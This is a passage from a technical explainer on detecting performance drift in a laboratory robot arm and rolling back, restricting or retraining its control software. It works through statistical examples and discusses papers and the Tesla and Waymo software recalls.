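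A success on a narrow vial, which has a normal failure rate of 3%, then subtracts 0.030 from the total, while a success on a wide one, with a rate of 0.5%, subtracts 0.005. The larger subtraction for narrow vials offsets their more frequent failures, so a change in the mix of vials alone no longer pushes the total upwards. The laboratory needs enough reference runs to estimate the failure rate for each kind of vial.

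The same paper notes that recording an outcome only as yes or no, when its timing is also available, can delay detection. For robots, this is a reason to monitor run time and retries as well as success, but each extra signal adds another chance of a false alarm. Monitoring ten signals on each of 20 arms requires 200 tests. Adding ln 200 ≈ 5.3 to every threshold keeps their combined rate of false alarms within the limit for a single test, but increases the delay in detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% from 155 runs to about 275. The correction is valid even when the signals are correlated, though it is then stricter than necessary. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) analyses a more specialised method for detecting a change in one of several streams of successes and failures.

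Laboratories can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few signals in advance. They can also average the wealth across signals if the martingales test the same hypothesis on the same sequence of runs. The average is also a martingale, so the original threshold still applies, and a large rise in one signal's wealth can set off the alarm.

### Gradual drift

Standard delay formulas assume a sudden change, but worn finger pads raise the slip rate gradually. In the earlier example, the vial arm's slip rate started at 0.5% and rose by 0.05 percentage points a week, which a comparison with the previous four weeks could hardly detect. A CUSUM with its normal rate fixed at 0.5% handles this better because it accumulates evidence. If the engineers design it to detect a rate of 2%, the total begins to climb steadily after about 12 weeks and reaches 6.9 around week 15. If they design it to detect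 1%, the total reaches 6.9 around week 10, when the slip rate has just doubled.

ADWIN can also accumulate evidence of a slow decline, because it compares the older and newer parts of a long window of runs. After it detects a change, however, it discards the older runs and compares later runs with the reduced success rate. It therefore needs a fixed reference alongside it, as does any test with a moving reference.

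### Rare, severe failures

Suppose the arm normally crushes one vial in 10,000 runs, and a new version crushes one in 1,000. A CUSUM designed for this change adds ln 10 = 2.303 for each crushed vial and subtracts 0.0009 for every other run. It takes an average of about 4,900 runs to raise an alarm, or 25 days at 200 runs a day, and the arm crushes about five vials in that time. An alarm requires at least three or four crushed vials.

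A faster test can't solve this, because the runs before the first crushed vial contain almost no evidence. A record with no crushed vials is also weak evidence that the rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without a crushed vial, which takes five months.

Counting near misses can shorten the time to detection. At the earlier ratio of 20 near misses to each broken vial, a tenfold rise in both takes the near-miss rate from 0.2% to 2%, which CUSUM detects in about 245 runs, or a little over a day. The laboratory first has to check that near misses and broken vials rise together, because some faults cause damage without warning.

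The laboratory should stop the arm and examine the recording after the first failure that could injure someone or destroy an irreplaceable sample. It should not wait for a statistical threshold, even though a single event cannot establish the failure rate.

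## Rolling back to an earlier version

Once the laboratory has good evidence that Monday's grasping version is causing the extra slips, it can restore the previous version. The operator of a web service can often do this in seconds by sending requests back to the old program. But a robot may be holding something at the time, and the old version has to work with the arm, camera and racks as they are now.

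### The steps of a rollback

Qin and colleagues describe the software part of the procedure. Their rollback controller deactivates the new version, reconnects the old one, repairs the records that direct requests to each skill, and logs what it did. A real arm needs further steps before and after these. For the vial robot, the whole procedure could run as follows:

1. A drift alarm, a severe failure or a decision by the operators triggers the rollback. The operators stop new runs from starting and save the recent logs.
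2. The arm reaches a state in which control can safely change hands. It finishes the current transfer if it can, or the fallback controller sets the vial down, so that the gripper is empty and the arm is still.
3. The operators cut the new version off from the motors. They also mark it as withdrawn, so that an update service that always installs the latest release doesn't bring it back overnight.
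4. They restore the old parameters with the matching interfaces, action scaling and force limits. The watcher's old thresholds return too, because the laboratory calibrated them on runs of that version.
5. The arm passes an acceptance test.
6. The arm returns to service, and the operators compare its results with the old version's own record.

Qin and colleagues mention LITHE, a system that can replace a control program without stopping the control loop, which runs 1,000 times a second. The vial arm doesn't need this because it can wait a few seconds for a run to end.

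Step 4 requires care because some settings belong to the policy and have to be restored with it. Suppose the old version outputs numbers between −1 and 1, its software multiplies them by 5 centimetres to get a movement, and the new release raised this factor to 8. If the rollback restores the old parameters but keeps the new factor, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 4 centimetres instead of 2.5.

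Other settings describe the robot's current state, and a rollback must leave them unchanged. If a technician remounted the camera last week, the old camera position file is now wrong, and restoring it could make every grasp miss. Operators can more easily tell which settings to keep if they have a record such as the robot profile in *RoboLineage*, which lists how the camera, joint and action data are connected, with their coordinate frames and timing.

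The acceptance test can check software and hardware separately. Engineers first replay recorded inputs to confirm that the restored version still produces its old motor commands. Replay can't reveal a badly measured camera position, so the arm must then move real vials. Thirty successes in 30 trials rule out only failure rates above about 10%, so the operators watch closely after step 6.

### Removal, demotion and restriction

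Qin and colleagues describe three ways to withdraw or restrict a version. A hard rollback removes it from active use immediately, which suits faults that could injure someone or ruin samples. In a soft demotion, the version also loses control of the robot but returns to isolated tests or shadow runs, where engineers can study the fault. In a profile demotion, it keeps working, but only in lower-risk settings. Their system has separate rules for simulation, for real robots under strict limits and for workspaces shared with people.

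If the new version handles wide vials better and narrow ones worse, the vial laboratory might restrict it to wide vials and use the old version for narrow ones. The laboratory would then need to keep both versions loaded on the arm, measure each vial reliably before choosing a version, and record each version's results separately. If the measurement is often wrong, the restriction gives little protection.

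### What has to be true for a rollback to work

Rollback works only if the old version still loads and runs. Qin and colleagues keep earlier versions in a registry so that they can be restored, but an update to the operating system, a camera driver or the firmware may stop an intact file from running. A checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed, can't detect this. The laboratory has to load the old version from time to time and run it on recorded inputs. It should also keep a copy on the robot in case the network is down when a rollback is needed.

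The old version must also suit the robot and its surroundings as they are now. Suppose the laboratory released the new version partly because its supplier had changed the caps. The old version slipped on 0.5% of the old caps, but it would slip on 4% of the new caps, compared with 2% for the new version. A rollback based on the historical record would double the number of slips. The laboratory can discover this only by comparing both versions on the same arm under current conditions.

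Partner modules are a third source of trouble. If engineers adjusted the placing skill to suit the new version's higher grip, the old grasping version will hand over each vial in the wrong position. The number of possible mismatches grows quickly with the number of modules. Three modules, each with an old and a new version, can form eight combinations. If engineers updated the modules one after another, only four of those combinations have ever run. Rolling back only the module that was updated first produces one of the four that have not. The laboratory can instead restore the old versions of all three, which discards two updates that may have been sound, or test the new combination as if it were a new release.

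Finally, the old version must be able to start from the current physical state. A policy trained on runs that begin with an empty gripper may behave oddly if it starts with a vial half inserted in a rack. Qin and colleagues tested their system in a simulator that restores an earlier state instantly. They acknowledge that this makes the problem trivial, and that a real arm may have to return to a safe pose while still touching things.

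They also list ways a planned rollback can fail in practice, including corrupted state, mismatched dependencies, a late trigger and the loss of the conditions for a safe abort. A late trigger can cause the other problems because partner modules and the surroundings have more time to change. For example, the old grasping version may be a good replacement at first but a poor one six weeks later.

### Recovery compatibility

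An upgrade can damage the means of reversing it, so Qin and colleagues check for this before activation. They call the property recovery compatibility. Their check covers four things: whether the system can still restore the old version, whether the fallbacks still work, whether the robot can still abort safely, and whether the monitor can still recognise the known signs of failure. A function *g* combines the results into a readiness score:

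$$\rho = g(r_{\text{rollback}},\ r_{\text{fallback}},\ r_{\text{abort}},\ r_{\text{detect}}).$$

If the score is low, the system limits how it activates the version or requires a person to review it.

The main example is a grasping upgrade that grips harder and skips the old version's check that the gripper is aligned with the object before it closes. This check was optional for grasping, so the upgrade broke no rule by leaving it out, and each grasp still passed the safety checks during a run. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check for its only precondition, that the gripper was aligned.

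In the vial laboratory, this could happen if the rollback procedure began by returning any held vial to its slot. The movement works when the gripper holds the vial straight, which the alignment check used to ensure. With the new version, the gripper sometimes holds a vial at an angle, and the same movement pushes it against the edge of the rack. The old policy still loads without error, but the arm can't safely reach the point where that policy could take over.

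Qin and colleagues don't specify *g*. As with the behavioural signature, a combined score can hide a serious weakness. If *g* were an average, a version that scored 0.3 for rollback and 1 for everything else would get 0.825, above their minimum of 0.80 for recovery compatibility. Using the lowest of the four scores instead would reject that version.

Checking a written description of the new version won't reveal a dependency that nobody wrote down. The laboratory can look for such dependencies by running the new version in a test area, interrupting it at each stage of the grasp and carrying out the whole rollback. But if the new version holds 5% of vials at an angle, ten interruptions while it is holding a vial have about a 60% chance of missing the problem. Engineers can improve their chances of catching it by placing some vials crookedly on purpose.

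### How staged release keeps the old version within reach

The old version stays in control during most of a staged release, so there is nothing to undo until the new version is activated. Engineers get more evidence at each promotion gate while the possible harm is still small.

The pipeline of Qin and colleagues first puts a candidate through the compatibility checks. It rejects a candidate with a broken interface and restricts one with unsuitable behaviour to isolated tests or shadow runs. If recovery is fragile, the system may activate the candidate only under monitoring that can trigger a rollback. The gates also depend on the setting, so the same candidate may pass for simulation, pass with conditions for a real robot and fail for a workspace shared with people.

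During a shadow run, the system measures how far the candidate's outputs are from those of the old version at each moment:

$$\Delta_{\text{shadow}}(t) = d\big(y_t^{\text{old}},\, y_t^{\text{new}}\big).$$

A shadow run can reveal crashes, slow responses and forbidden commands on real camera images. It can't show what the candidate's own actions would have caused, because every new image results from the old version's actions. Suppose the candidate steers the gripper 1 millimetre too far left in each plan. In a shadow run, the old version keeps the gripper on course, so the measured difference stays at 1 millimetre. If the candidate controlled the arm, these errors could add up to a centimetre after ten plans, and the gripper might miss the cap. The measured difference can also look alarming when the candidate has simply chosen a different but equally good path.

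Qin and colleagues propose running the candidate's commands in a parallel simulator to predict their effects. These predictions are only as reliable as the simulator's model of friction, glass and rubber. In the team's experiments, shadow runs exposed regressions that isolated tests had missed, but the experiments were done entirely in simulation.

The next stage is a limited release, in which the candidate controls only some of the real robots. Web services do this by sending, say, 5% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. One robot can't divide its work that way, because two versions can't command the same motors at once. It can alternate versions between runs, but each run then starts with the scene as the other version left it. If the new version crushes a vial, the old version can't retry the task on that vial the way it could retry a failed web request.

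Operators can install a new version on only part of a fleet. In the earlier example of 50 arms that each make 20 runs a day, CUSUM needs about 155 runs to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. This takes a few hours if all 50 arms use the new version, and a day and a half if only five do. In both cases, the new version causes about 16 extra failures before the alarm, because detection depends on the number of runs.

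The limited release reduces the number of extra failures if there is a further delay. If the outcome labels arrive a day late, the full fleet makes another 1,000 runs with the bad version, bringing the total to about 116 extra failures. With the limited release, the five arms make another 100 runs, and the total is about 26. The other 45 arms also provide a comparison under the same conditions on the same days, and they can keep working while the five are rolled back.

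The choice of robots affects which problems a limited release can reveal. If two of the 50 arms have an older camera, a random group of five will include neither 81% of the time. The laboratory should therefore choose arms that cover every hardware type, and run the release long enough to include cold mornings and narrow vials.

### Identity and certification during a limited release

Operators of safety-critical robots may have to show that the robot in service is still the one an inspector certified. They can identify its software by a hash, a short code that changes if any of the underlying data change. This causes difficulty during a limited release, because the hash normally changes with every new version and again after a rollback.

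Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-DEPLOY*, propose a way to keep the hash constant when a skill is updated. They compute it from the robot's standing instructions, operating rules, assigned profile, supervising software version and skill names, but not the skills' versions. A robot with the skills "grasp" and "place" therefore keeps the same hash when "grasp" moves from version 1.0 to 1.1, but gets a new one if it acquires a third skill.

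ICAN-Deploy puts a new version on a provisional list for a trial period, which lasted 30 seconds in the tests. If the results are acceptable, the software moves the version to the active list in a single indivisible step. If the results are poor or the release program crashes, the software clears the provisional entry and the old version remains active.

The tests used a simulated Franka arm. Across 100 releases, the hash was the same at all 400 recorded steps. With skill versions included in the hash, each release produced three different hashes. The system went back to the old version after all 50 crashes induced during trial periods. Without the crash-handling code, the new version stayed provisionally active in all 50 cases.

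The hash stays constant by design, since none of its inputs change. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that a much later version of the grasping skill could apply far more torque under the same identity. In a learned policy, nearly everything that determines how the robot moves is in the parameters, which the hash doesn't include. The hash can show that the list of skills and the rules are unchanged, but an inspector who certified the robot's behaviour also needs the version and its test results.

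Uptane, a framework for updating car software, signs new records for every update. ICAN-Deploy argues that this is too burdensome for robots that receive frequent updates, because a million vehicles updated weekly would need a million identity changes a week. Keeping the hash constant avoids this real burden, but only by leaving out the change that most needs checking. The vial laboratory could record both the constant hash and the exact skill versions.

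By default, ICAN-Deploy promotes a new version even if nobody uses it during the trial period, which is risky for robots. The vial arm makes 200 transfers a day, or about one every seven minutes if they are spread evenly over 24 hours. About 93% of 30-second trial periods would therefore include no new transfer, and most releases would pass without a single grasp. Requiring a minimum number of runs instead of a minimum time would prevent this.

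### When to roll back, retrain or only raise an alert

A rollback helps only if the old version would do better than the current one, and drift often has causes that affect both. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for choosing among these three responses when a deployed model gets worse.

One system retrains the model only if it has detected drift, has enough recent outcome labels and has measured a real loss of accuracy. If there are signs of drift but one of the other conditions fails, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. Every retrained model goes through a two-stage limited release. The system restores the previous model if the new one performs poorly or fails a basic check, or if the incoming data are corrupt.

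After a rollback, the system waits before retraining. If poor performance caused the rollback, a severe enough decline can end the wait early. If corrupt data caused the rollback, the system waits until the data recover or a time limit expires. The vial laboratory would need the same rule. If a smeared lens made the arm fail for a week, retraining on that week's recordings would fit the policy to smeared images, and the new version might do worse once someone cleaned the lens.

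Input checks also work immediately, but accuracy can't be measured until the labels arrive. The smeared lens could show up in image statistics on Monday, while the outcome labels for Monday's runs arrive on Tuesday.

To compare strategies, Sadeghian and colleagues count correct predictions and subtract the cost of each response:

$$U = N_{\text{correct}} - C_r N_r - C_a N_a - C_b N_b.$$

Here $N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each *C* is the cost of one such event, measured in prediction errors. By default, an alert costs 5% as much as retraining and a rollback costs 20%.

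If retraining the vial arm's policy costs as much as 200 failed transfers, then by the same ratios a rollback costs as much as 40 and an alert as much as 10. If Monday's version causes three extra failures a day, a rollback that fixes the problem pays for itself in about 13 days, and retraining in about 67. If worn pads are the cause, neither fixes the problem, and the cheapest useful response is an alert that brings a technician. These ratios may understate the cost of rollback on a robot, where restoring a version includes physical trials.

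Sadeghian and colleagues compared their rules with six other strategies on eight public data streams and five partly artificial ones. When the cost of retraining was low, strategies that retrained often did best. When it was higher, the three-response rules beat periodic retraining, retraining after every detected drift, and doing nothing on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs on each. The rules also retrained too early, before any real drift had begun, one eighth to one third as often as the strategy that retrained after every detection.

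The evidence for rollback was weaker. On the stream with corrupted data, which was designed to show the value of rollback, rollbacks occurred, but strategies that simply retrained did better. When one retraining was weighted the same as one error, removing the limited release, which also made rollback impossible, improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams.

All 13 tests counted correct predictions on replayed data, so none had a policy controlling a robot. The scoring counts every error equally, but a robot's error may cause a short delay or an injury. Retraining that takes few resources but leaves no option to restore an earlier version is much less attractive when a bad version can do damage before anyone notices. The separate conditions for each response are more useful to the vial laboratory than the scores.

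The laboratory should roll back if the old version does better on the same arm under present conditions and the other requirements for a rollback are met. It should retrain if both versions perform poorly because of a lasting change, such as new caps, and it has enough reliable recordings. It should issue an alert if the evidence is limited or the cause is mechanical. If the possible harm is severe, it should stop or restrict the arm before choosing among these responses.

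### Tesla's withdrawal of Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla rolled back a version of Full Self-Driving Beta within a day of releasing it. Full Self-Driving Beta was a driver-assistance program, and Tesla let a limited group of customers try new versions on public roads.

Tesla reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that it released version 10.3 late on Saturday 23 October, and that customers began to report false collision warnings and automatic braking for no reason the next morning. Elon Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2 the same day, according to NDTV (2021).

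Customers therefore found a fault that Tesla's internal tests had missed. Musk said that no internal testing could cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. According to NHTSA's record, the problem came from an inconsistency that could make the car's software assign a negative velocity to other vehicles, which triggered false warnings and braking.

The fault also affected more than the feature under test. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* describes a near miss in which a Tesla reportedly braked and tried to steer around an object that wasn't there, although its driver said Autopilot was off. Switching off the new driving feature would not have been enough in that case, because the same release had changed the emergency braking.

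The old version was a stopgap until Tesla issued a corrected release soon afterwards. Justia's *TESLA MODEL 3 2017*, a copy of the official recall summary, lists the remedy as an over-the-air software update and the start of the recall as 25 October. Using an old version this way is easier when it is recent and the cars have hardly changed since.

The recall covered 11,728 cars in that summary and 11,704 in The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Releasing the update to a smaller group first might have revealed the fault while exposing fewer cars. If one car in 100 had shown the fault overnight, a first group of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such car. Posky (2021) reports in *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue* that 0.2% of the cars, or about 23, still lacked the repair on 29 October. Fleet operators need a plan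 for robots that are switched off or out of contact when a rollback begins.

Tesla still had legal duties after repairing the cars. InsideEVs quotes NHTSA as saying that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when it uses an over-the-air update to fix a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk.

### Recalls that needed a new version

Sometimes every recent version has the fault. Another Tesla recall concerned a function that let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the function first appeared in version 2020.40.4.10, and the remedy was version 2021.44.30.15, planned for early February 2022. Rolling back would have meant restoring software from before 2020.40.4.10 and losing about a year of other changes, whereas a new release could remove only that function.

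Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 also led to new software. The company's driverless taxis had passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. People outside Waymo revealed the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after media reports of an incident in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of violations. The district said some of them happened in November, after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

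An older version would have helped only if it had handled stopped school buses correctly. A good overall driving record wouldn't establish that for either an old version or a new one. Even if a taxi wrongly passes one stopped bus in 100, showing with 95% confidence that an update had brought the rate below 1% would take about 300 such encounters without a violation. These encounters accumulate slowly in ordinary driving, so most of the evidence has to come from staged tests and simulation, as with Cruise's pull-over.
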